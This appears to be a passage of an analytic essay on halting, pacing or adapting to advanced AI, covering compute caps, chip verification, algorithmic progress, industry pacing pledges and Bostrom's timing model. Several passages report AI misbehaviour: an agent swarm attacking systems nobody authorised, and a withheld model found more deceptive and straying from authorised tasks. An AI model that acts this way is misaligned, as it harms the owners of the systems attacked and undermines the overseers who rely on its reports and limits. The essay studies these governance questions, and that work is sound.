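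Intelligence agencies probably already know where the largest data centres are. Scher and colleagues think agencies could also find those with about 10,000 chips, but are unsure about those with 1,000 and expect difficulty finding those with fewer than 100. To find the smaller ones, police and regulators would check sales records, protect whistleblowers and interview the technicians who build data centres. New chips are easier to track because inspectors can follow them from the factory.

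Some clusters would escape detection, and how much that matters depends on how far the limit is below the computation needed to train a dangerous system. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s could exceed the limit of 10^24 operations in about 12 days. If a dangerous system needs 10^27 operations, the same cluster would take 32 years to train it. The search therefore doesn't have to find every cluster, as long as the computation needed for a dangerous system doesn't fall.

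### Checking what the chips do

The treaty would let people keep running existing models, so inspectors would have to distinguish that from training new ones. Training needs much faster connections between chips than running a model does, so inspectors could require slow cables. They could also install cameras, measure electricity use and rerun a sample of declared jobs to check that the owner had described them truthfully.

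Aguirre would put most of the controls in the chips. A chip could be built to connect only with others on an approved list, or to stop working unless an authority regularly renewed its licence. It could also prove roughly where it is. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies quickly enough to a coded message must be nearby.

He thinks current chips already have the features needed for a first version. Scher and colleagues think the chips' owners could probably defeat those features, and expect it to take two to five years to develop a version that could resist a government. Until then, they want inspectors in the data centres or the chips switched off. Their caution seems justified for a treaty between rivals, because governments have far more skill and money for breaking into chips than phone thieves do. But requiring inspectors also makes it harder to win support for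 the treaty, since American and Chinese companies would each have to admit inspectors from the other country.

The plan is also out of date in one important respect. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models didn't obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence just by running. They warned that once such models existed, a halt would have to control their use as well as the training of new ones, and that nobody knew how hard this would be. METR's 2026 estimate that AI accounts for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic suggests that such models now exist. A halt agreed in December 2026 would need to stop people from using them for AI research, which looks much more like ordinary office work than a giant training run does.

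### Better algorithms

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) that progress in algorithms is much harder to police than access to chips. As algorithms improve, any computing power that escapes the controls becomes more dangerous.

Suppose, for illustration, that a dangerous system needs 10^27 FLOP with today's methods and that the cap is 10^24, a thousand times lower. If better methods cut the computation needed to a third each year, the system would fit under the cap after about 6.3 years (solving 3^t = 1,000).

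| Yearly gain in efficiency | Years until the system fits under the cap |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 17 |
| 2 times | 10 |
| 3 times | 6.3 |
| 6 times | 3.9 |
| 10 times | 3 |

How long the cap lasts also depends on the starting gap. At threefold growth per year, each factor of ten in the gap adds about 2.1 years, so if a dangerous system needed only 10^26 FLOP, the cap would last about 4.2 years. Nobody knows how much compute such a system would actually need.

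Most estimates of past efficiency gains are around threefold a year, with wide margins of error. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, in which the computation needed to reach a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months. At that rate the example cap would last seven years, or anywhere from about four to twelve within the study's margin of error. The paper also cites a newer estimate of 3.22 times a year, with a range of 1.54 to 6.75, but this is based on the price of running models rather than the cost of training them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2 to 6 times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared individual models directly and got a median of about 10 times a year, but cautions that this method is quite unreliable.

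These averages hide large jumps. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured gains (on a logarithmic scale) to a single change, the switch from an older design to the transformer. A cap might therefore hold for years and then fail suddenly. The paper also found much smaller gains in small training runs. At 10^16 FLOP, efficiency may have improved only about 20-fold in a decade. If that pattern continues, some future improvements will help little below the cap, though 10^16 FLOP is a hundred million times smaller than the example cap.

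Algorithms may not improve at past rates during a halt. Progress would probably slow with fewer researchers and less computing power for experiments, but AI that does research would speed it up. Lifland and colleagues attribute a 1.7-fold speed-up to AI at one company. With that speed-up, an improvement of 3 times a year would become about 6.5 times, and the example cap would last 3.7 years. An outlaw project could also catch up with a leader who had paused. Assuming that the computing power needed halves every eight months, Carlsmith calculates that a project with 10% of the leader's computing power would draw level in a little over two years, and one with 1% in about four and a half.

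Both plans let governments respond by lowering the cap. But to keep pace with threefold annual gains, a cap of 10^24 would have to fall to 10^22 in just over four years. Sixteen chips can perform that much computation in a week. After a few more years, governments would have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

### Stopping the research itself

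Scher and colleagues therefore want to ban some research as well, though they dislike the idea. The ban would cover more efficient ways to train general AI, methods for spreading training over many small sites, and better AI chips. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal if it didn't advance general abilities.

To enforce the ban, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. The leading companies have perhaps 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred may be essential. A precedent for tracking such people is the International Science and Technology Center, which from 1994 found peaceful work for former Soviet weapons scientists so that they wouldn't sell their skills.

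This would make a large secret programme difficult to run, but a small team looking for a new approach on ordinary computers could escape notice. Automated research makes detection even harder, because a government could use AI agents in place of many of the scientists whom foreign officials would want to interview.

Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that a determined government could enforce such a ban at home, as governments already do with some biological and chemical research. The United States and China would find it much harder to rule out secret projects by each other. He thinks the surveillance needed for high confidence would be "extremely scary in itself". Max Hodak's warning that a ban on training would mean an exhaustive surveillance state therefore applies more to algorithms than to chips, because policing ideas affects anyone with the relevant knowledge, while counting chips mainly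 affects companies with large data centres.

### Punishing a breach

Under the draft treaty, members would usually respond to a violation first with sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, a member could sabotage the offender's computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres, and the others would promise not to retaliate. Countries that never joined, or that left after the required year's notice, could also be attacked if they tried to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues point to Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and to the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025.

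In both cases the target was a country without nuclear weapons. Bombing a data centre in China or the United States could start a nuclear war, and the treaty offers no good way to stop either country from cheating. Inspectors could demand access to a suspicious site within 24 hours, but only if the treaty's governing council agreed unanimously. The council would at first consist of only the United States and China, so each could veto an inspection of itself. Each would also run its own intelligence operation, so in practice they would deter each other much as nuclear powers already do.

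Carlsmith suggests building approved data centres where other countries could easily destroy them, so that nobody would gain much by expelling the inspectors. A cheat would then need more time, but governments would have to leave some of their most valuable assets exposed.

### Deciding when to start again

A halt meant to be temporary needs a rule for ending it. Scher and colleagues suggest waiting until researchers have a multi-year record of solving problems in alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims people intend) and agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. They also want strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored project to take the next steps.

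Carlsmith thinks a stop is easier to design than a procedure for approving new development. Inside one country, a company can show its evidence of safety to a regulator that keeps its secrets, as makers of aircraft and medicines do. An international body would employ people from rival countries, so if an American company explained its methods to that body, the United States would have to assume that China would soon have them too. Secret projects could then use the methods, which would make the remaining restrictions less effective.

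Countries could avoid this by sharing their methods openly, but then the leader would lose its advantage. They could also approve nothing and put off the problem. Carlsmith doubts this would work for long, because he expects any halt to weaken after some years, and by then somebody would need to know how to build the next systems safely. AI-assisted checks might one day confirm that a system is safe without revealing how it works, but nobody has shown that they can.

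The rules of a halt also depend on its purpose. Carlsmith wants to use the time mainly for alignment research, much of it done by AI, because human researchers are few and slow. Governments would then have to let some laboratories run capable models on many chips, which would make cheating easier to disguise. Scher and colleagues doubt that early AGIs could solve alignment problems quickly, or that people could trust their answers. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book inspired the draft treaty, would first use the time to make humans more intelligent. Carlsmith expects that to take more than a decade unless people find a way to run human minds on computers.

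Carlsmith also warns against setting an impossible standard for resuming development. About 0.75% of people die each year, and he assumes a 0.1% yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI. If a safe superintelligence would end both, another year's delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk of losing control by at least roughly 0.1 to 1 percentage point. The threshold is near the low end for someone who cares mainly about humanity's long-term survival and near the high end for someone who cares mainly about people alive now. Carlsmith thinks the first few years of a halt would easily meet this standard, but later decades might not.

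### Concentrated power and authoritarian rivals

Of the harmful side effects a halt might have, Carlsmith worries most that international enforcement could push all advanced AI into a single project, or depend on one country with overwhelming military power. The draft treaty shows how power could become concentrated even with two countries in charge. Inspectors from either country could refuse permission for any training run above 10^22 FLOP anywhere in the world, and the two governments could together amend the treaty for everyone else.

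Scher and colleagues reply that not halting would be worse, because they expect that a private company would then build superintelligence, leaving perhaps one to ten people in control of it. Aguirre argues that his controls would be less intrusive, because regulators would see how much computation a chip performed but not the data or the model. Carlsmith agrees that unrestrained development could also concentrate power, and suggests expiry dates for emergency powers, public reporting and several independent overseers. These replies are reasonable, but they depend on the assumption that AI would give its owners such power. Someone who doubts that has little reason to accept new controls to prevent it.

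Some also fear that a halt would help dictatorships. Democracies might obey strict rules at home while authoritarian governments cheated, or countries that are behind might use the halt to catch up. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would give up America's technological lead. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, it would have only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. An agreement that froze every country's position would avoid much of the problem, but it would have to be enforceable in countries without a free press or independent courts. Carlsmith thinks advocates of restraint have been too slow to admit this trade-off.

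### Who supports a ban

In October 2025 people began signing a statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it could be done safely and there was "strong public buy-in". Tens of thousands eventually signed. By September 2026 the demand had reached legislatures, and *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) described bills in the United States and Britain. More than 70 British MPs and peers asked Andy Burnham to support a ban proposed by the MP Alex Sobel, but the government said a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

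In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Andrea Miotti (2026) of the campaign group ControlAI urged governments to act without waiting for another warning. The same month, world leaders at the United Nations called for pacing and coordination. Aguirre (2026) welcomed this in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* but asked for practical solutions. In *We must pressure AI companies*, his colleague Mark Brakel (2026) wanted people to press AI companies to limit recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to develop better AI.

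Nearly all of this support is for banning superintelligence alone, but the draft treaty would require governments to give up AGI too. The safety audits in the White House accord of September 2026 fall far short of either ban.

Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their treaty doesn't exist, and propose starting with smaller steps that build trust. Aguirre proposes that the United States pause first, require companies to register large training runs within about a year, and negotiate with China and other chipmaking countries. The American pause could end if others refused to follow. Carlsmith expects attitudes to change as AI disrupts more people's lives, and cites the Second World War to show that countries can make enormous efforts when they feel threatened. But unlike the Allies, who were fighting enemies that had already attacked them, countries would have to halt AGI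 development before it caused the disaster they wanted to prevent.

Waiting for public opinion to change also makes a halt technically harder. Each year, companies install more chips, algorithms need less computation, and models become better at AI research. In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought their proposed treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately. The same treaty might no longer work if governments adopted it five years later.

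### How long a halt could last

Lack of political will can prevent a halt of any length, but political will could change quickly, and whether a halt would then work is a separate question. The technical objections mostly concern how long a halt could last. If algorithms keep improving, a fixed cap on computing power will eventually fail. Governments could gain time by lowering the cap, but only until it covered equipment that ordinary people own. To make a halt permanent, they would have to stop the relevant research everywhere, including secret research and research done by AI, and nobody has a convincing way to do that. A discovery that made powerful AI possible with very few chips could end even a short halt, perhaps without warning.

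The difficulty of approving new systems is a serious obstacle to a halt that has to end safely, but not to one meant to be permanent. Fears about concentrated power apply to both kinds of halt, and more strongly the longer the controls last, since emergency powers tend to outlast the emergency. The danger of helping authoritarian states depends less on how long the halt lasts than on whether those states join and whether others can check that they comply.

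Carlsmith estimates that a large coalition could be reasonably confident of preventing the most dangerous systems for at least a few years, and perhaps much longer, but he doubts a halt could last several decades. His estimate seems about right for controls on chips, although he published it in March 2026, before METR's estimate gave stronger evidence that AI is speeding up AI research. Scher and colleagues hope a halt could last decades because they think a research ban could work. Even if they are wrong, a five-year halt would be valuable to anyone who thinks the most useful safety work could be done in that time.

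## Slowing development without stopping it

People who think a halt is impossible or unwise can still support pacing, in which companies keep training new models but increase their capabilities more slowly so that safety work can keep up. A pause interrupts training for a limited time, while a halt may have no end date.

Slowing development could succeed even if AGI is inevitable in the long run, because the inevitability argument doesn't establish when AGI will arrive. Someone who is sure that it will arrive can still prefer that it arrive in 2032 rather than 2028, if researchers would know by 2032 how to control it.

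The sooner people expect AI to become dangerous, the more they would need developers to slow down to gain a given amount of time. If developers would reach a dangerous level of capability in T years at today's speed, they would reach it in T/s years at a fraction s of that speed. Slowing to two-thirds of today's speed gains a year if the danger is two years off, but if it is one year off, developers have to halve their speed to gain the same amount of time.

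The extra time is worth less if safety research slows down too. Researchers learn a lot from the newest models, so building those models later could delay their findings. But researchers would also have longer to study each model before the next one replaced it.

### What the extra time is for

Dwarkesh Patel asked the US senator Bernie Sanders what a pause would be for. The question is fair because a delay that nobody uses only postpones the danger. People also want a delay for different reasons. A legislator who hopes to protect workers needs time to pass laws and find money. An alignment researcher needs capable models and the computing power to study them, which a strict pause might take away.

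Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, thinks that slowing down in 2023 to study the alignment of that year's models would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, because those models couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. He argues that researchers can learn a great deal from today's models about what goes wrong and why. He believes that if developers spent an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability, they could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure. The delay would also give the public more time to decide how to use the technology.

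Two developments changed Amodei's mind about slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. The damage was small, but he worries that a similarly misaligned and more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

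His answer is reasonable but incomplete. He doesn't list the problems researchers must solve before development speeds up again, and "a year or two" is his own judgement. Developers could make the answer more precise by naming a result in advance, such as a test that reliably catches deception, and holding back the next large gain in capability until they achieve it.

### Amodei's three steps

Amodei's plan starts with embedded evaluators. Each frontier company would give an outside team, such as METR, the kind of access its employees have, including desks, badges and company laptops. The team would check that the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both the finished models and how they were trained. The rest of the plan depends on these checks because a company can't safely slow down if it is relying on its rivals' promises alone. Anthropic committed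 to this step without waiting for other companies.

He also wants frontier companies in democratic countries to agree to common safety standards and to limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. He ranks several possible agreements by difficulty, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. It would be harder to get rival countries to test models before release, and harder still to agree on a speed limit for AI that improves itself.

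Amodei argues that countries would give up relatively little strategic advantage by accepting a speed limit that took them from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast." He compares the limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other. The comparison works better for incentives than for inspections, because satellites could count missile silos, but nobody has a comparable way to measure how much of a laboratory's progress comes from its own AI.

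### Who agreed, and to what

Several of Amodei's rivals endorsed the plan within days, but not all on the same terms. Huamani (2026) collected their responses in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*. Sam Altman said that pacing doesn't mean stopping and that progress will stay rapid, though "slower than it otherwise could be". He promised OpenAI would also admit embedded evaluators. Demis Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed work. He had already proposed a standards body, probably paid for by the industry and modelled on the authority through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves.

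Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". But in an interview that summer he had doubted that officials without deep technical knowledge could judge whether a model was ready for release, and had preferred to give competitors a week or two to test it. Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed both deliberate pacing and embedded evaluators, but said a handful of organisations must not control the process. These positions are compatible with more testing, but they would conflict once somebody had to decide how fast is too fast, because Musk would give competitors a large part in that decision and Nadella would spread it across countries and universities.

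Mark Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated slowdown. He argued that every laboratory already has the responsibility and the incentive to move at a safe speed, partly because it faces "significant liability" for harm. His own company, Meta, had held back its Muse agent for months, according to Business Times' *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse for Months* (2026). Jensen Huang of Nvidia likewise said that market forces were enough and no new laws were needed. Huang has said that AI companies should "run as fast as they can", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (2026).

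Zuckerberg's argument holds for ordinary product failures. A company that sells an unreliable assistant loses customers and lawsuits, so it has a reason to delay release. The argument fails for the largest harms, because no company could pay for damage greater than its own worth, and the threat of a lawsuit doesn't deter a company if nobody would survive to sue. Careful companies also lose customers to faster ones, which is why Amodei wanted coordination.

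### The White House accord

President Trump objected to slowing down, and the White House didn't want the United States to lose its edge over China. On September 29, 2026, Trump gathered the industry's leaders, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

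The one-page accord provides for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members, and refers vaguely to future laws or regulations. Trump called it "morally binding", but *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that it is voluntary. It also doesn't limit the pace of development, so Zuckerberg and Huang's companies could sign it without changing their position, even though both men had rejected a slowdown two weeks earlier.

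Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as complete, with the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety. The accord gave Amodei part of what he wanted by spreading the idea of outside evaluators to companies that had not volunteered for them, but evaluators can verify a slowdown only if someone has agreed to one.

### The antitrust obstacle

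Companies that agree to slow down together may also be breaking the law. Competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to sell less or to delay better products, because such agreements usually hurt customers. An agreement to release weaker models than the companies could build would look much the same, whatever the companies' motive. Even OpenAI's charter raises this issue, because it commits the company to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI before OpenAI does.

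The legal journal Lawfare argued that uncertainty about antitrust law discourages companies from cooperating on safety, and that the problem is most acute for a coordinated pause. It quoted one leading company as expecting to slow down or pause if other frontier developers "also did so in a verifiable manner". The company is unlikely to do either if antitrust law prevents the others from giving that assurance.

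Altman said OpenAI could start work on safety without waiting for an antitrust exemption. Amodei wrote that some of the most useful forms of coordination would need government support. Both can be right, because a company can test its own models more carefully without anyone's permission, but a shared limit on speed is an agreement between competitors and could raise antitrust problems.

*Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal from the Centre for the Governance of AI, suggests some ways around the problem. It describes four versions of a scheme in which developers pause when tests find dangerous capabilities. Developers could act voluntarily under public pressure, agree with one another to pause, submit to a shared auditor, or obey a law that requires the tests and the pause. An agreement between developers carries the clearest antitrust risk. A law would probably carry the least, since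 companies would be following a statute rather than a private agreement, but a legislature would have to be willing to pass it.

### What actually slowed down

By early December 2026, companies had delayed some products. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks people had authorised. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

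A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, so customers waited only weeks. The decision still matters because a leading company gave up a planned launch despite fierce competition. But holding back a release does not by itself slow research. OpenAI could use what it learned from GPT-6.1 Astra to build the next model, and companies can use unreleased models for their own work.

Meta's delay of Muse is similar, and Zuckerberg cites it as evidence against coordination. Altman also said OpenAI would postpone selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". That might protect the company from some pressure to hurry, but on the same day OpenAI announced a range of more autonomous products.

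There is no good public evidence that capability has grown more slowly. METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing at about twice the historical rate suggests the opposite, although progress might have been even faster without the new precautions. To tell whether the precautions slowed progress, evaluators would need to see how much computing power each company uses for capability research, how long it waits between training a model and using it internally, and whether either figure changed after September.

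### Why Amodei still opposes stopping

In November, in the second part of his essay, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he thinks companies can build it safely. He asked instead for legislation requiring risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators, along with a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement and measures to pace the frontier as a whole. Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by then.

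The worry about authoritarian states is a weaker objection to a halt that also binds China, and Amodei's own plan needs China to accept some limits too. China would give up less under a speed limit than under a halt, but a speed limit might be harder to enforce, because an inspector can tell more easily whether a data centre is idle than whether its research is going too fast. If the US and China ever found a way to enforce a speed limit, they would also have removed one of the main reasons for calling a halt infeasible.

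Amodei's argument depends even more on his belief that companies can build AI safely. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that he has to assume careful work and moderate caution will make the risk acceptable. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thinks even Anthropic's best practices are badly inadequate. If he is right, pacing gives people more time with methods that still won't work. If Amodei is right, a halt would set medical progress back by years and add little safety. They disagree about how hard alignment is, and better evidence on that would do more to settle the choice between pacing and a halt than further argument about China.

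### Catching up when the limits lift

Limiting the training of larger models could lead to a sudden jump in AI capabilities when the limit ends, if chips and algorithms keep improving in the meantime. Researchers call the potential that goes unused during the limit an "overhang". The jump might be more dangerous than steady progress because nobody would have had time to learn from intermediate models.

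Suppose better chips and algorithms triple the effective computing power available to developers every year. After a two-year pause, developers could increase the amount they use ninefold at once. If a limit had instead let them double their use each year, they would already have quadrupled it, and the remaining jump would be only 2.25-fold. Pacing therefore causes a much smaller overhang than a pause of the same length. The gap still widens, reaching about 7.6-fold after five years, so governments would need to ease the limit gradually instead of lifting it at once. They would also need to keep enforcing it during the easing, when companies would be most eager to be rid of it.

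Other people fear that a pause would never end. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, describes how this could happen even if everyone sincerely meant the pause to be short. Each time the date for resuming came, leaders might put it off, like a person who has decided to go swimming but stands at the edge of the cold water thinking "not yet". If the people in charge were always fairly young and healthy, each new group might also have its own good reasons to wait a few more decades.

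Slowing development largely avoids the danger that a pause becomes permanent, because nobody has to make the frightening decision to restart. Gradually stricter limits could still amount to a ban. Expiry dates on the limits would help, but if the limits expired before the safety work was done, developers would face pressure to go ahead anyway. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay unless one developer or international body controlled the timing.

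He lists other ways a pause could go wrong. If it came too early, it might seem pointless afterwards and make people less willing to accept another. Exemptions for national security could move the work into secret military programmes. If governments ignored calls for a pause and no disaster followed, the people who made those calls could lose credibility. Pacing reduces some of these risks, but it could still lead to another that he lists, regulation that produces paperwork without reducing the real dangers.

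### Who should set the pace

Dave Karpf, who often analyzes technology executives' manifestos, thinks Amodei is genuinely concerned but is the wrong person to set the pace of AI development. Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company will revise them if they get in its way. Karpf observed that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public, which went ahead in November.

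Karpf's most useful objection is about the embedded evaluators. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but banks admit supervisors because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. If they earned as much as Anthropic's engineers, the money would come from people deeply invested in Anthropic, and if they earned a fifth as much, they would eventually apply for jobs there. He thinks the arrangement would resemble the one between the energy company Enron and its auditor Arthur Andersen, which failed to stop an enormous fraud.

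New evidence for his general point emerged the same month. According to Basu, The New York Times reported on the day of the White House accord that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Embedded evaluators might have heard the same warnings, but without the power to act on them, they could only have issued more warnings.

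Karpf is less fair when he says Amodei wants to trust the industry to regulate itself. Amodei had asked governments to require other frontier companies to accept embedded evaluators, and in November he proposed that federal law should set a minimum that states could exceed. He also said companies that obey the law should still be liable for harm they cause through carelessness. These proposals would address part of the objection, but only if legislators pass them. Until then, Anthropic can end its evaluators' access at any time.

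A regulator could charge every frontier company a fee and use the money to pay evaluators it chooses itself, so that evaluators don't depend for pay on the companies they evaluate. It could also let evaluators publish their findings even if a company objects. Hassabis's standards body would need the same protections, since the companies would fund it. The companies' response to such rules would be better evidence of their sincerity than their essays are.

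### When would people alive today want superintelligence?

In his paper, Bostrom addresses how long a delay would be worthwhile, which most arguments about slowing down leave vague. He considers only people alive now. About 170,000 people die every day, and he assumes that a superintelligence under human control could cure disease and ageing. He therefore rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette and compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

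He begins with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. He supposes that with it, everyone would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and live another 1,400 years on average. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching gives people more expected years when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which holds for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40, the limit would be 33%.

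The choice looks very different when people can also wait for better safety methods. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch and m₁ the rate after a successful one. Bostrom sets m₀ at 2.5%, which corresponds to 40 remaining years, and m₁ at about 0.07%. The risk of catastrophe starts at p₀ and shrinks at a continuous rate k as researchers make progress. If the launch comes after t years, a person's expected remaining life is:

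(1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−kt)) / m₁

The first part counts the years people live before the launch, and the rest counts the years afterwards, multiplied by the chance of surviving until the launch and the chance that the launch goes well. Expected life is longest if the launch comes when the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + k), or immediately if the risk is already lower than that. The table gives the best delay in years from Bostrom's formula. The percentages in the top row are relative, so a risk of 20% that falls by 10% in a year becomes 18%.

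| Risk if launched now | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year | Risk falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 20% | 0 | 0.7 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 0 | 9.4 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| 80% | 14.3 | 13.8 | 4.6 | 1.9 |

Long delays are best when the risk is high and safety work progresses at a moderate pace. A short wait is enough if that work moves very fast, and if it moves very slowly, people keep dying while waiting does little to reduce the risk.

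### A simpler rule

People can use a simpler rule, close to the one Carlsmith applies to a halt, to decide whether to wait one more year before launch. Let m be the share of people who die in a year and r the current risk of catastrophe. Someone alive today survives an immediate launch with probability 1 − r. If the launch comes a year later and the risk has fallen by d, that person survives with probability (1 − m) × (1 − r + d). Waiting improves their chance of survival when d is greater than roughly m × (1 − r).

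The 170,000 daily deaths Bostrom cites amount to about 0.8% of the world's population each year. With m at 0.8% and r at 20%, the threshold is 0.008 × 0.8, or 0.64 percentage points. So another year of delay is worthwhile for people now alive if it lowers the risk from 20% to below about 19.4%.

This threshold is much lower than the one in Bostrom's model, which is about 2 percentage points because he uses a death rate of 2.5%. That rate is an average over the decades in which today's population will grow old and die, while 0.8% is a better fit for the next few years. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, Bostrom's formula gives a best delay of about eight months, but the simpler rule with m at 0.8% gives about ten years. The true answer would be somewhat less than ten years, because more of today's people would die each year as they aged.

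People's preferences also change the result. If they value each future year 3% less than the one before, Bostrom's eight-month delay becomes about 2.6 years. If life after superintelligence would be much better as well as longer, they should wait less. The old, the sick and the poor generally have more to gain from an early launch than comfortable, healthy people, so giving priority to the worst off would also shorten the delay.

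### Where in the process to wait

Bostrom thinks the timing of a delay matters as much as its length. Before AGI exists, researchers can only study weaker systems. Once they have AGI, he expects a few weeks or months of very rapid progress on safety, followed by perhaps a year of fast progress and then diminishing returns. In many versions of his model, the best course is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching AGI quickly and then waiting for months or a few years before using it widely.

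That conflicts with Amodei's plan to slow down on the way to AGI, and it depends on a clear gap between having a dangerous system and launching it. Bostrom acknowledges that there may be no single moment of launch. AI companies already use unreleased models to help build the next ones, so a system could become dangerous inside a company before anyone decided whether to release it. The need to stay ahead of competitors would also make a late pause difficult. Bostrom favours having the leading developer use up its lead on extra precautions, but notes that current leads are a few months at most.

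### What the calculation leaves out

Bostrom warns that his analysis doesn't by itself support any policy, and in a note introducing *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online he advises readers not to fixate on the numbers. Many people would also reject the paper's way of counting. In a footnote, Bostrom allows the risk to mean the expected share of the population that dies. A launch certain to kill 96% of people would then pass the first test if the other 4% lived for 1,400 years each, since 4% of 1,400 is 56 years. One reader also pointed out that ordinary people want things the calculation omits, such as a world that doesn't end and that they can still understand.

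Future generations are by far the largest omission. Extinction would prevent any later generations from living, whereas the deaths of everyone now alive from ordinary causes would not. Bostrom leaves this question for later work but cites his 2003 argument that even very long delays could be best for humanity as a whole if they reduced existential risk.

For someone who cares mainly about humanity's survival, Carlsmith's 0.1% yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from other causes replaces the death rate, and the threshold falls from 0.64 to 0.08 percentage points. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, similarly concluded that delay tends to reduce total risk when the risk from AI is high compared with all other risks combined. He added that war or an overhang of unused hardware could make AI riskier during the delay. If a badly designed slowdown raised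 the risk in those ways, it would fail even the lowest threshold.

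## Adapting society to AGI instead of preventing it

Any slowdown ends eventually, and people then have to live with whatever developers have built. Supporters of absorption want to prepare for that by changing society so that a given AI system does less harm. Some think adapting is the only option, because they regard AGI as unstoppable.

### What absorption would consist of

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected from an AI capability, taking as given how far the capability has spread. The paper compares this with climate policy, in which mitigation means emitting less carbon dioxide and adaptation means coping with the warming that still occurs. Governments do both, and the OECD estimates that 27% of climate finance goes to adaptation.

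In their account, AI causes harm in five steps: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, that use causes an initial harm, and the initial harm leads to wider damage. Restrictions on AI companies affect development and spread. Adaptation affects the later steps by making dangerous use harder (avoidance), making it less likely to succeed (defence) or limiting the damage afterwards (remedy).

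Suppose a criminal uses AI to write emails that trick a company's staff into giving access to secret files. The company can avoid some attacks by making its employees' names and contact details harder to find. It can defend itself by letting only a few people open the most sensitive files, and only with a colleague's approval. If the criminal gets in anyway, false documents planted among the real ones make the stolen material less useful. The table gives some of the paper's suggestions for other risks.

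| Risk | Avoidance | Defence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-made lies in an election | Make social media users prove they are human | Record where photos and videos came from | Rerun the election in extreme cases |
| Attack on a power grid | Cooperate with other countries to catch attackers | Use AI to find and fix flaws first | Give hospitals backup power |
| Overreliance on AI for important decisions | Limit automation until a system proves trustworthy | Require human oversight | Remove a harmful AI from its role |

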